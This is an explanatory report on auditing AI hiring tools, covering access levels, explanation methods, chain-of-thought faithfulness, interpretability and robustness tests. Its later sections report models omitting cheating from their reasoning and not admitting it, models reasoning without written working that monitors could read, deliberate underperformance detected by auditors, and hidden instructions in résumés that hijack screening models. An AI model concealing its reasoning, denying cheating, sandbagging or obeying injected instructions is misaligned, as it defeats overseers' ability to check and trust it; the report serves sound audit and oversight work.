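| 3. Inputs | High | Medium | Recruitment | External audit |
| 4. Outcomes | High to medium | High to medium | Credit scoring | External audit |
| 5. Parameters | Medium | High | Facial recognition | External audit |
| 6. Learning goal | Medium | High | Algorithmic trading | Internal or external audit |
| 7. White box | Low | Very high | Self-driving vehicles | Internal audit |

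*Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) made early use of the scale. It restated the levels as seven "audit phases", although an auditor doesn't normally work through the levels in order.

It is surprising that the right-hand column gives the deepest access to internal auditors, since its example is a self-driving car, which can kill people. The UCL group gives the practical reason that full disclosure to an outsider would require many agreements. But financial auditors are outsiders and still get unrestricted access to a company's people.

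### Which level does a hiring audit need?

The UCL researchers gave different answers about how much access auditors need to recruitment systems. Their table puts recruitment at level 3, but *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2021) recommends a high level of access for high-risk systems "such as those used in recruitment". The 2024 article also recommends white-box access where risks are medium to high. An employer who read both articles wouldn't know whether to demand the training inputs or the entire system.

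New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the 2024 article places these at level 4 because they measure differences in outcomes between groups. But an auditor can compare the interview rates of men and women without performance appraisals, and the article's own table lists this test, "bias in outcome", at level 3. The mistake may come from the word "outcome", which means the tool's decision in one place and the person's later performance in the other.

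The auditor can calculate both rates with less access than level 3 provides. A log of each applicant's gender and whether the tool passed them is enough, so the auditor doesn't have to run the tool or read any résumés. The scale has no level for access to such a log, although the log would cover the actual applicants, while the training data cover past employees.

The difference between levels 3 and 4 matters to anyone writing a rule. An auditor who sees only the tool's decisions can report that women get fewer interviews. The auditor also needs some evidence of how well people perform to show that the tool rejects capable women more often than capable men.

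### Is black-box access enough?

In 2024, outside audits of the most advanced AI systems relied mainly on black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a high level of scrutiny requires more. Nobody can test every possible input, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures and backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in the model. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the fault. Even a system that passes simple statistical tests for discrimination may reach its decisions by biased reasoning.

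With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would affect the output most, instead of searching by trial and error, and can also study what the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. A white-box auditor can also test whether a program can predict from the model's internal activity if the user is conservative or liberal. If no program can, that is much stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a hiring tool internally represents an applicant's gender.

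Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Examining the data can reveal faults that nobody would think to test for. Researchers who did this found images of child abuse in widely used training datasets. This access is separate from white-box access, since an auditor might see all of a model's parameters without knowing who labelled its training data. The UCL scale combines the two kinds of access, so an auditor with the full design history of a hiring tool but only black-box access to the tool itself has no obvious place on it.

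Developers' main objection is that auditors could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. Auditors could run white-box tests through an interface that never lets them copy the model. They could work in a secure room on the developer's premises, as inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts and laws could bind them to confidentiality and independence, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues suspect that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them.

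Most of the evidence comes from large language and image models. A hiring tool with a dozen inputs has fewer places where a fault could go unnoticed, so the argument about untested inputs is weaker there. The risk that a developer will tailor the outputs to the tests is the same.

The case for limited access is partly about what auditors can realistically get. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, a 2026 survey, observes that competition is making AI companies more secretive, which makes black-box methods more attractive. Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), argue that black-box access should be the minimum because it works for any type of model, shows how the system actually behaves, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They leave open when auditors need more.

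*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also treats black-box access as a minimum, but any deeper access depends on the risks and the level of assurance the auditor wants to give. In the UCL approach, access depends partly on how much a business "feels comfortable" disclosing. The 2026 proposal is closer to accounting practice, because under auditing standards an auditor needs the same evidence whether or not the client is comfortable disclosing it.

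### Experiments on access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much auditors gain from deeper access to a model. They trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and used a neural network as a simulated auditor to estimate the gap between each model's average predictions for two groups. They varied the auditor's access, the number of queries (from 4 to 100) and the size of the auditor's network. Seeing more of the model's internals reduced the average error by only one to three percentage points. More queries reduced it by four to ten points when the auditor's network was reasonably large.

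The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. An auditor who wants to compare interview rates for the hiring tool should therefore ask for more applicants' records before asking for the model's parameters.

In another experiment, the developer sometimes cheated by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a similar input that had received the opposite decision. For example, the developer of a hiring tool that rejected a woman might show the auditor the result for a similar applicant whom the tool accepted. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by the chance that the auditor would rank a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Auditors who saw only the decisions stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they made. On average, seeing the raw scores added 0.08,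 and seeing the model's internal layers added roughly another 0.11.

Limited access is therefore good enough for measuring the gap if the developer is honest, but poor for detecting a dishonest developer. The UCL scale describes how much the auditor sees, on the assumption that the material is genuine. Financial auditors do not assume that a company's records are genuine, so they write to its bank to check them.

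Deeper access has limits too. Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise lies by four large language models. With full access and the most data, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. The experiments on groups and cheating used models with five inputs, so their exact figures may not carry over to a commercial hiring tool.

### Repairs, ratings and certificates

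After the assessment, the developer repairs the faults and the auditor checks the system again. Some repairs concern people, such as training the developers to recognise bias. Others concern the algorithm or its data, such as adding more women's records or limiting how many queries each user can make. An auditor with deeper access can give more precise advice. For example, an auditor who can see that the hiring tool penalises career breaks can recommend removing that input.

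The 2024 article sketches this process for the two ends of the scale. At level 7, the auditor interviews the developers and the business team about their goals, examines the system with the developers and writes a report. The developers then rebuild the system, and another audit checks that it meets its targets. At level 1, the developers assess themselves, receive recommendations and finish with a document that sets dates for further checks. Fixing a failure on one target can worsen performance on another, so the auditor should re-test more than the part that failed. The group also recommends periodic audits, especially after an update.

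This arrangement creates an independence problem. The UCL group assumes that the auditor will usually recommend the repairs. An auditor who recommends removing an input and then judges the new version is partly judging their own advice. ForHumanity's independence rule would not allow this.

The group proposes reporting the results as traffic-light colours. In an audit, green means that the system complies and performs well, amber that it complies but performs less well, and red that it does not comply. The same colours can track performance after launch, when amber means satisfactory and red means poor. Managers can read the colours at a glance, but the article doesn't define the boundary between green and amber.

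A good rating covers only the rules the auditor used. A hiring tool could comply with New York's bias rules and still break data protection law. For risks that nobody has anticipated, the group suggests "red teaming", in which people act as attackers and look for weaknesses.

The group imagined that an audit could lead to certificates for a whole system, for one of the four targets, for the engineers, or for a "responsible AI officer" similar to a data protection officer. They left open who should issue certificates and whether the issuer should be separate from the auditor. They also expected insurers to cover algorithms, with premiums based on the risk found under each target. Because an insurer would have its own money at stake, it might have more reason than the developer to want a strict audit.

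### The framework applied to recruitment

Kazim and colleagues considered how the framework would apply to hiring tools. They suggest auditing the data, the model and the development process. The auditor checks whether the input data include protected characteristics or proxies for them. Amazon's tool, for instance, had penalised résumés containing the word "women's". The auditor also looks for signs that the model fits its training data too closely to work on other people, and reviews the documents from the development process, including any earlier comparison between groups.

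Kazim and colleagues consider bias the most acute of the four targets in recruitment and list six ways to measure it. Two of these require a true outcome for each applicant, which an employer doesn't have for people it rejected. They suggest comparing the tool with another process, such as manual screening. This fills the gap in the data, but it makes the judgement of recruiters, who also discriminate, the standard for the tool.

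To be explainable under the framework, a hiring tool would give rejected applicants a reason, so that they can understand the decision and perhaps do better next time. The tool should also be robust, partly so that employers do not filter out the best candidates. Privacy is especially important because hiring tools may process sensitive information such as race.

The framework lists the risks that developers and employers face: breaking the law, damaging the company's reputation, losing money and losing control of the system. Harm to a rejected applicant counts mainly when it leads to lawsuits or bad publicity. An auditor who used this list to set priorities might pay little attention to a tool whose unfairness nobody was likely to notice. Brown, Davidovic and Hasan avoid this problem by starting their audit with the interests of everyone affected.

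Kazim and colleagues would adjust the depth of the audit to the circumstances. They consider a tool riskier if it acts without human control or relies on contentious evidence, such as the emotions it detects in applicants' faces. They also think a simple filter early in the process is likely to be low-risk, while a tool that chooses people for the final interview needs closer inspection. This is debatable, because an early filter may reject far more people, often before any human has read their applications.

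## How can an auditor test whether decisions are explained?

Explanations help rejected applicants contest decisions and help developers find faults in their own tools. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 already requires reasons for credit decisions, and credit-scoring firms comply by listing usually no more than four reasons.

### What counts as an explanation?

*Towards algorithm auditing* distinguishes interpretability from explainability, though many people use the words interchangeably. Interpretability is how well an observer can see cause and effect in a system and predict what it will do with a given input. Explainability is how well someone can describe the system's internal workings in human terms. A recruiter who has noticed that the hiring tool's scores rise with the test mark can predict the next score without knowing how the tool calculates it. The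 difference between the two concepts is small, and the UCL group treats them as a single audit target.

The group also divides explanations in two ways. An explanation can be built into the model, or a separate technique can produce it after the fact. It can be global, covering the model's behaviour in general, or local, covering one decision. For the hiring tool, the combinations might look like this:

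| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Built in | A published list of the points that each qualification earns | One applicant's points, added up |
| After the fact | A chart of which inputs most influence scores across all applicants | An estimate of what raised or lowered one applicant's score |

Researchers and designers mostly want global explanations. Applicants, judges and regulators mostly want local ones.

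A built-in explanation seems preferable because the explanation is the model itself. The usual objection is that complex models are often more accurate. The UCL group calls the standard picture of this trade-off between accuracy and explainability "highly debatable", because a simple model may be the most accurate after the developer has heavily processed its inputs, and that processing makes the model hard to explain. An applicant learns little from a list of points if one entry is the logarithm of average months per job.

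### LIME: a simple copy of the model around one applicant

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains a single prediction by any model. Suppose an applicant with a test mark of 60 and four years of experience scores 0.55, just short of the 0.6 needed for an interview. The program invents a large number of similar applicants by varying her mark and her experience, then runs them all through the hiring tool and records the scores. Next, it fits a simple formula to those scores, counting the invented applicants who most resemble her more heavily and keeping only the few inputs that matter most. The result might be:

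score ≈ 0.55 + 0.01 × (test mark − 60) + 0.02 × (years of experience − 4)

The formula's multipliers explain the decision. An extra mark adds about 0.01 to the tool's output for this applicant and an extra year adds about 0.02, so six more marks would probably have got her an interview. The formula is a "local surrogate", which means it approximates the tool only for applicants similar to her. For someone with a mark of 95, another mark might add nothing.

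LIME needs only the tool's scores, so an auditor could run it at access level 2. The UCL group puts surrogate explanations such as LIME at level 3, where the auditor has real inputs to help invent plausible applicants. In experiments reported in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, people without expertise used it to pick which of two models would work better in the real world. They also used it to improve a poor text classifier by changing its inputs. These results are decent evidence that such explanations help people find faults, but they don't show that any particular explanation is right.

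### SHAP: sharing a score among the inputs

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a group's winnings among its players according to what each contributes. In SHAP, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the difference between one applicant's score and a baseline.

Take an applicant who scores 0.75. The baseline, the average score when nothing is known about the applicant, is 0.30. With her test result alone the expected score is 0.50, and with her experience alone it is 0.45. How much each input adds depends on which comes first, so the method averages over both orders:

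| Order | Test result adds | Experience adds |
|---|---|---|
| Test result first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 |
| Experience first | 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30 | 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The shares add up to 0.45, which is the rise from 0.30 to 0.75. On its own, one input would add 0.20 and the other 0.15. The remaining 0.10 comes from having both, and the method splits it equally between them.

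A dozen inputs give 4,096 combinations to evaluate, and 30 give more than a billion, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other people and averages the scores. An auditor should ask who those people are. If they are successful employees instead of all applicants, the baseline will probably be higher, and the same applicant's test result may get a smaller share.

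### What would count as passing?

The UCL group lists tests of explanations for each access level but doesn't set a pass mark. An auditor can still check whether an explanation exists, whether it is stable and faithful to the model, and whether the person affected can use it.

An auditor needs only level 1 to test whether explanations exist. The auditor draws a sample of rejected applicants from the employer's records, checks that each received a reason, and checks that the developer keeps a dictionary of what the inputs mean. This would make a good yes-or-no rule, but an employer could easily satisfy it with a reason as vague as "We received many strong applications."

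To test stability, the auditor can generate an explanation for the same decision 20 times and count how often the same inputs rank highest. LIME generates its applicants at random, so the explanation can vary from run to run, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of the method's uncertainty. The auditor can also compare the explanations for two nearly identical applicants. Both tests are possible at level 2. The UCL group places "stability of explanations" at level 5, where the auditor can alter the model's parameters slightly and see whether the explanations change.

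An explanation can be stable but consistently wrong. To test whether it is faithful, the auditor can change an input that it cites and check whether the score changes as predicted, which again requires level 2. For example, if LIME indicates that each extra mark adds 0.01 to the score, but the score stays at 0.55 when the auditor raises the mark from 60 to 66, the explanation fails the test.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) describes two more demanding tests and their limits. One compares the explanation with the true importance of each input, which people rarely know outside artificial examples. The other, "Remove and Retrain", retrains the model without the inputs the explanation ranked highest. If the new model does just as well, the ranking is suspect. Retraining requires about level 6 on the UCL scale. The result can still mislead,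 because if age is removed, years of experience may carry much of the same information.

The UCL table puts "accuracy of explanations" at level 4, where the auditor can see the true outcomes. But the auditor can check faithfulness, the match between the explanation and the model, without knowing how well anyone performed in the job. Outcomes would instead help the auditor judge whether a high test mark is a good reason to interview someone.

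Explanations from LIME and SHAP can also misrepresent a model, sometimes because its developer intended it. An auditor should therefore generate the explanations independently, for applicants the developer did not choose, rather than rely on examples the developer supplies.

Testing whether applicants can use an explanation requires experiments with people. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, distinguish explanations for novices from those for data experts and AI experts. The measures they collect include users' understanding of the system, their trust in it and their performance on a task. An auditor could show volunteers an explanation and ask which of two changes to the application would raise the score, using level 2 access to find the correct answer. Trust is a poor measure by itself, since a fluent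 but false explanation may increase it. An explanation should also give applicants something to work on, such as "Six more marks would have earned you an interview" rather than "your test result contributed 0.25".

### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used tools such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. They were concerned when the methods disagreed about which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked, or whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. One had seen an applicant's bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The data scientists didn't mind the numbers themselves differing, because LIME reports multipliers and SHAP reports shares.

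The researchers turned these complaints into measures. Suppose LIME ranks an applicant's top three inputs as test mark, experience and degree, while SHAP ranks them as experience, test mark and career break. Two of the three inputs appear in both lists, so "feature agreement" is 2/3. Neither is in the same position in both, so "rank agreement" is zero.

They then compared six methods on models trained on criminal records, credit applications, news articles and images. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, which had 20 inputs. For news articles, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90, when both worked with large patches instead of single pixels.

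In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. For an applicant with 15 years of experience, one more year might add nothing to the score, so LIME would give experience a multiplier near zero. SHAP might still give it a large share, because the applicant has far more experience than average. In an audit, though, a developer who can choose among six methods after seeing the results can choose the one that leaves the career break out of the top three. The IAASB's requirement that different practitioners should reach reasonably consistent results suggests fixing the method, its settings and the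 comparison group before testing starts.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it, with the developer setting how much disagreement to accept. This would make audits more repeatable, but two methods can agree and both misrepresent how the model works, so the auditor would still have to test their explanations against the model.

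### Written reasoning as audit evidence

Recruitment platforms increasingly use large language models, which can write out a step-by-step argument, which researchers call a chain of thought, before recommending an interview. This text may not be faithful to how the model reached its recommendation, although it looks like an ideal explanation because it exists for every decision and is in plain English that an applicant could read.

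Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models screen real résumés, varying only the signals of race and gender. When the instructions included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The researchers searched the models' written reasoning for any mention of race or gender, both by keyword and by having another model read it, and found none. They then looked closely at the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, which had specific training in reasoning, changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. The reasoning never mentioned the signal there either, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have seen sensible assessments of qualifications and missed the signal's effect on the decisions.

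Other experiments add a hint, such as a suggested answer, to a multiple-choice question and measure how often the model acknowledges the hint when it changes the model's answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, acknowledged the hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 openly available reasoning models and found rates from 40% to 90%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without planted hints.

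These percentages are rough. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 13 percentage points. Young also found, by counting keywords, that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87% of their working notes but only 29% of their final answers. The auditor of a hiring tool should therefore ask for the full reasoning record, not just the summary that the employer sees.

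More recent models may be harder to check this way. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, warns that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). One of these properties is that models need to write out their working. In the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

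Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where the model needs the steps to reach the answer. Screening a résumé is easier, so the model in a hiring tool can reach a decision without the written reasoning and still produce a plausible justification.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models had little control over what their reasoning revealed. By November, OpenAI had found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some kinds of training can increase this control. It also predicted that reasoning would become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

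The reasoning is still worth collecting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that read it did far better than those that saw only a model's actions and final outputs. An auditor who reads in it that the applicant may soon take maternity leave has found something serious, but learns little if the reasoning contains nothing of the kind. In that case the auditor should treat it as accountants treat an explanation from the finance director, as a claim that needs other evidence. Asking the model afterwards is no substitute. When AISI tested models for cheating on tasks, the models often left the cheating out of their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked.

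Training might make models' reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that carries more information about their output. Monitoring improved in all three models whose reasoning had previously become less revealing. However, reasoning can be enough to predict a rejection and still omit the applicant's gender, so an auditor would have to repeat the résumé experiment on the retrained model.

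### What interpretability research offers an auditor

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, which gives an auditor evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own explanations. The white-box test that Casper and colleagues describe can show that a model represents an applicant's gender, but not that gender affects its decisions. The auditor has to test for that effect by changing the internal activity that represents gender and checking whether the decisions change.

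Karvonen and Marks did this with four open models. They averaged each model's internal activity over texts about one group and texts about another, and used the difference between the averages as the direction representing race or gender. Then, as the model processed each résumé, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gap in interview rates, which had reached 11 percentage points in one model, usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. Since little else about the models' behaviour changed, this is strong evidence that race and gender had been affecting their decisions, whatever reasoning they produced.

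The method also worked when the résumés contained no names but mentioned a historically Black college, even though the researchers had derived the direction from a separate set of artificial examples. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

On the UCL scale, such a test needs level 7 or close to it. Karvonen and Marks could not run it on Claude, Gemini or GPT-4o, whose developers do not release the models' internals. The test also covers only the factors the auditor thinks to examine. They tested two racial groups and two genders, so their results do not cover age, disability or pregnancy.

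Ideally, the auditor would get a list of everything that influenced a decision. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt at this. They break a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to label. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* summarises an exercise in which auditors used them to look for models that were deliberately underperforming. The auditors found suspicious features this way but could not reliably avoid false alarms. A feature labelled "career break" would therefore give the auditor of a hiring tool a reason to run the résumé experiment with and without the break. The auditor could then report the result of that experiment rather than the feature itself.

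## How is robustness tested?

*Towards algorithm auditing* groups four criteria under robustness: accuracy, resistance to attack, a fallback plan with general safety, and reliability with reproducibility. The auditor of a hiring tool would ask how often the tool is right, whether somebody can manipulate it, what happens when it fails, and whether the same application always gets the same answer. Good results on one criterion are little evidence of good results on the others. For example, a tool that rejected everybody would be reproducible and impossible to manipulate, but it would wrongly reject every qualified applicant.

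### Average and worst-case accuracy

To measure accuracy, the auditor first needs a measure of error. The loss, written L(y, f(x)), is the cost of predicting f(x) when the true outcome is y. In the simplest version, the loss is 0 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one. The expected loss is its average over everyone the tool might judge:

expected loss = E[L(y, f(x))]

Here E means the average over the whole population of applicants. Nobody can observe that population, so the auditor averages the loss over a sample that the developer did not use for training.

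Suppose an employer hires 1,000 applicants without looking at the tool's scores and appraises them a year later. If the tool judged 900 of them correctly, its estimated expected loss is 0.10 and its accuracy is 90%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or ±1.9 percentage points. The auditor should also check how many of the 1,000 did the job well, because if 900 did, a tool that recommended everybody would also be 90% accurate.

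Few employers would hire 1,000 people to test a tool. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a test that requires no hiring. They wrote résumés that exactly met the requirements in a job description, then made a weaker or stronger version of each by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger résumé in 96% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. This tests whether a model can read a résumé, but not whether the qualifications in it predict good work.

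Average accuracy also assumes that applications arrive in the form the auditor tested. The second formula, for adversarial risk, drops this assumption:

adversarial risk = E[max L(y, f(x + δ)), over all δ in Δ(x)]

Δ(x) is the list of permitted changes to application x, such as saving it in another file format. x + δ is the application after one of these changes. The auditor tries every change on the list, keeps the worst result for each applicant and averages these worst results. The list includes "no change", so worst-case accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

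In the example, the tool judged 900 applicants correctly and stays correct under every permitted change for 840 of them. For the other 60, at least one permitted change, such as switching from PDF to Word, makes the decision wrong. The tool's worst-case accuracy is 84% (±2.3 points), and its adversarial risk is 0.16.

An audit opinion on robustness should rest on the tool's worst-case accuracy of 84%. If the criteria require 88%, the tool passes on its average accuracy of 90% but clearly fails on its worst-case accuracy, and an auditor who reported only the average would hide the problem that the audit was supposed to find. The report should still include the average, because the worst-case figure assumes that every applicant sends the version the tool handles worst, so it does not predict everyday performance.

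### Who decides which changes are harmless?

The 84% means little without the list of changes tested. If the list included only changes of file format, perhaps 885 applicants would keep a correct decision, and the tool would pass the 88% limit. Adding layout changes might reduce the number to 860, and adding rewording might reduce it to 840. A developer who can shorten the list can therefore choose the result, so the auditor should set the list before testing and publish it with the opinion.

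A robustness test should exclude changes that alter the correct answer. Deleting a degree from a résumé, for example, should change the score. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) allow only changes small enough to leave the true answer the same. According to *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), researchers claimed a trade-off between adversarial risk and ordinary risk because their definition did not exclude changes that alter the true answer.

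Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, show how an auditor could check a list. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each résumé in five forms: the original bullet points, a wordier version, continuous paragraphs, a version with AI-style polish, and one with a layout jumbled as if by file conversion. A program rejected any version that lost a required fact or added a skill, which left 505 of the 510.

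Six small, openly available language models scored the résumés one at a time. When both résumés in a pair changed from the original form to another, the models ranked the two candidates differently in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons. A version of Llama 3.1 was the best at identifying the stronger candidate, but it changed its ranking in 29.6% of comparisons. Some changes corrected an earlier mistake, and a move from a tie to a preference also counted, so the figures measure instability rather than error. Two simple word-matching programs changed only 4% to 5% of their decisions, but they picked the stronger candidate only about half the time.

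Changing the order of two applications can change which one a model prefers, even though their contents stay the same. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) asked four language models to compare two résumés. All four chose the stronger one more often when it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first. An auditor who tests applications one at a time would miss this effect if the employer's tool compares them in pairs.

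If there are only a dozen file formats and layouts, an auditor can test every application in all of them, and the worst-case figure is exact for that sample. Nobody can test every possible rewording, so the auditor has to search for ones the tool handles badly, and any that the search misses make the tool look more robust than it is. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) warns that a weak search "may give a false sense of security".

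Uesato and colleagues tested five published defences for image classifiers by searching harder for small image changes that cause errors. Accuracy fell below 10% for four of the five, including two that had scored 75% in the original kind of test. These four defences had made such changes harder to find without eliminating them. An auditor should therefore describe the search in the report and call the result an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

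### Attacks, failures and fallback plans

The formula for adversarial risk also covers deliberate attacks, in which someone looks for the worst change. The list of changes must then include whatever an attacker could do, as well as what honest applicants do by accident. Attackers can also corrupt the training data or try to recover personal data from the model. The privacy audit covers attempts to recover personal data.

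Language models can also be attacked through instructions hidden in a résumé, because they receive both the résumé and their own instructions as text. In tests, Roy and colleagues cut the models' compliance with hidden instructions from about 96% to below 6% by adding rules about who may change a decision and marking the résumé as separate from the instructions. An employer with 10,000 applicants might still find 6% too high.

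A fallback plan determines what happens when the tool fails. For example, if the tool cannot read a file, it should pass the application to a recruiter instead of giving it a low score, because nobody would notice that mistake. The auditor can test the plan by submitting damaged files and disconnecting a service that the tool relies on. *Towards algorithm auditing* includes "circuit-breaking", or stopping the system automatically when something goes wrong, among its remedies.

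Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this kind of resilience by dividing accuracy during faults by normal accuracy. If the hiring tool's accuracy fell from 90% to 72% when a service timed out, the ratio would be 0.8. The paper's overall reliability score excludes safety violations, because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. For a hiring tool, such a catastrophe might be deleting a whole day's applications.

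The UCL group connects general safety with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system obeys a rule for every input in a stated range. Suppose an applicant scores 0.63. Her test mark could be wrong by up to two points either way, and each point changes her score by at most 0.01. Her score must then lie between 0.61 and 0.65, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so no error of that size can stop her from getting the interview.

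A complete verification method always determines whether the rule holds, given enough time, but it can take impractically long for a large model. An incomplete method, which calculates outer limits on the result as in the example, is faster but sometimes cannot prove a true rule. Both suit models with a modest number of numerical inputs. For a language model that reads résumés, someone would first have to define exactly which texts have the same meaning, which is much harder than stating a range of marks.

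The group's formula for verification gives the share of nearby inputs that satisfy the rule. This amounts to a proof only if the count covers all of them. Even then, the proof covers only the stated rule. It can show that a small error in the mark won't change a decision, but not that the decision was right or that the employer has a fallback plan.

### A stability audit of two personality tests

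*An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) audited two commercial tools, Humantic AI and Crystal. Their makers claim they can predict job applicants' personalities from a résumé or LinkedIn profile, and employers can use the scores to rank candidates. Both tools score four traits known as DiSC: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness (which Humantic AI calls "calculativeness"). Humantic AI also scores the "Big Five" traits common in psychology. The company behind DiSC advises against using it to screen applicants.

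The researchers tested the vendors' own assumption that scores stay the same across file formats, sources and time. They did not try to settle whether personality predicts performance. In their eight-step method, the auditor describes how employers use the tool, identifies what the vendor assumes, chooses the conditions to vary, collects realistic data, prepares pairs of inputs that differ in one condition, sets measures and limits, runs the tool, and calculates the instability.

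Ninety-four graduate students in technical subjects at New York University supplied the data, which comprised 89 résumés, 92 LinkedIn profiles and 32 Twitter accounts. Between November 2020 and September 2021, the researchers ran these through ordinary subscriptions, which cost about $3,000. This needed only level 2 access on the UCL scale.

For each trait, they compared the ranking of the students under the two conditions using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated. They took their limits from the literature on psychological testing, where 0.90 is the bare minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 is desirable. They also tested whether a change moved everyone's scores up or down. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations among the traits:

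| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of the résumé | 0.233 to 0.526 | 0.177 to 0.712 |
| Same résumé, one month later | Identical scores | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |
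| Twitter account, 7 to 9 months later | Not applicable | Identical scores |

Crystal's steadiness score was about 30 for two people's plain-text résumés and about 60 for the same résumés as PDFs. For two other people, using a PDF roughly halved the score. Humantic AI handled different file formats well, but adding a LinkedIn address to a résumé changed its rankings drastically, apparently because the tool then took its information from LinkedIn. Earlier uploads could also affect later results. When the researchers submitted a résumé that was blank except for an email address the tool had previously received with a LinkedIn address, it returned the earlier personality profile.

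The figures comparing Humantic AI's scores for LinkedIn profiles and résumés are probably too favourable, because most of the résumés mentioned LinkedIn. For the 27 that did not, the correlations ranged from −0.310 to 0.297, so a student's rank by résumé barely predicted their rank by profile.

The comparisons over several months are harder to interpret, because the students may have edited their profiles in the meantime. Humantic AI also noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined to stay neutral, but could not rule out that the company then changed its model. The cleanest result is the low correlation between Crystal's scores for résumés and its scores for LinkedIn profiles. The researchers scored both on the same day, and Crystal gave identical scores whenever they resubmitted the same résumé.

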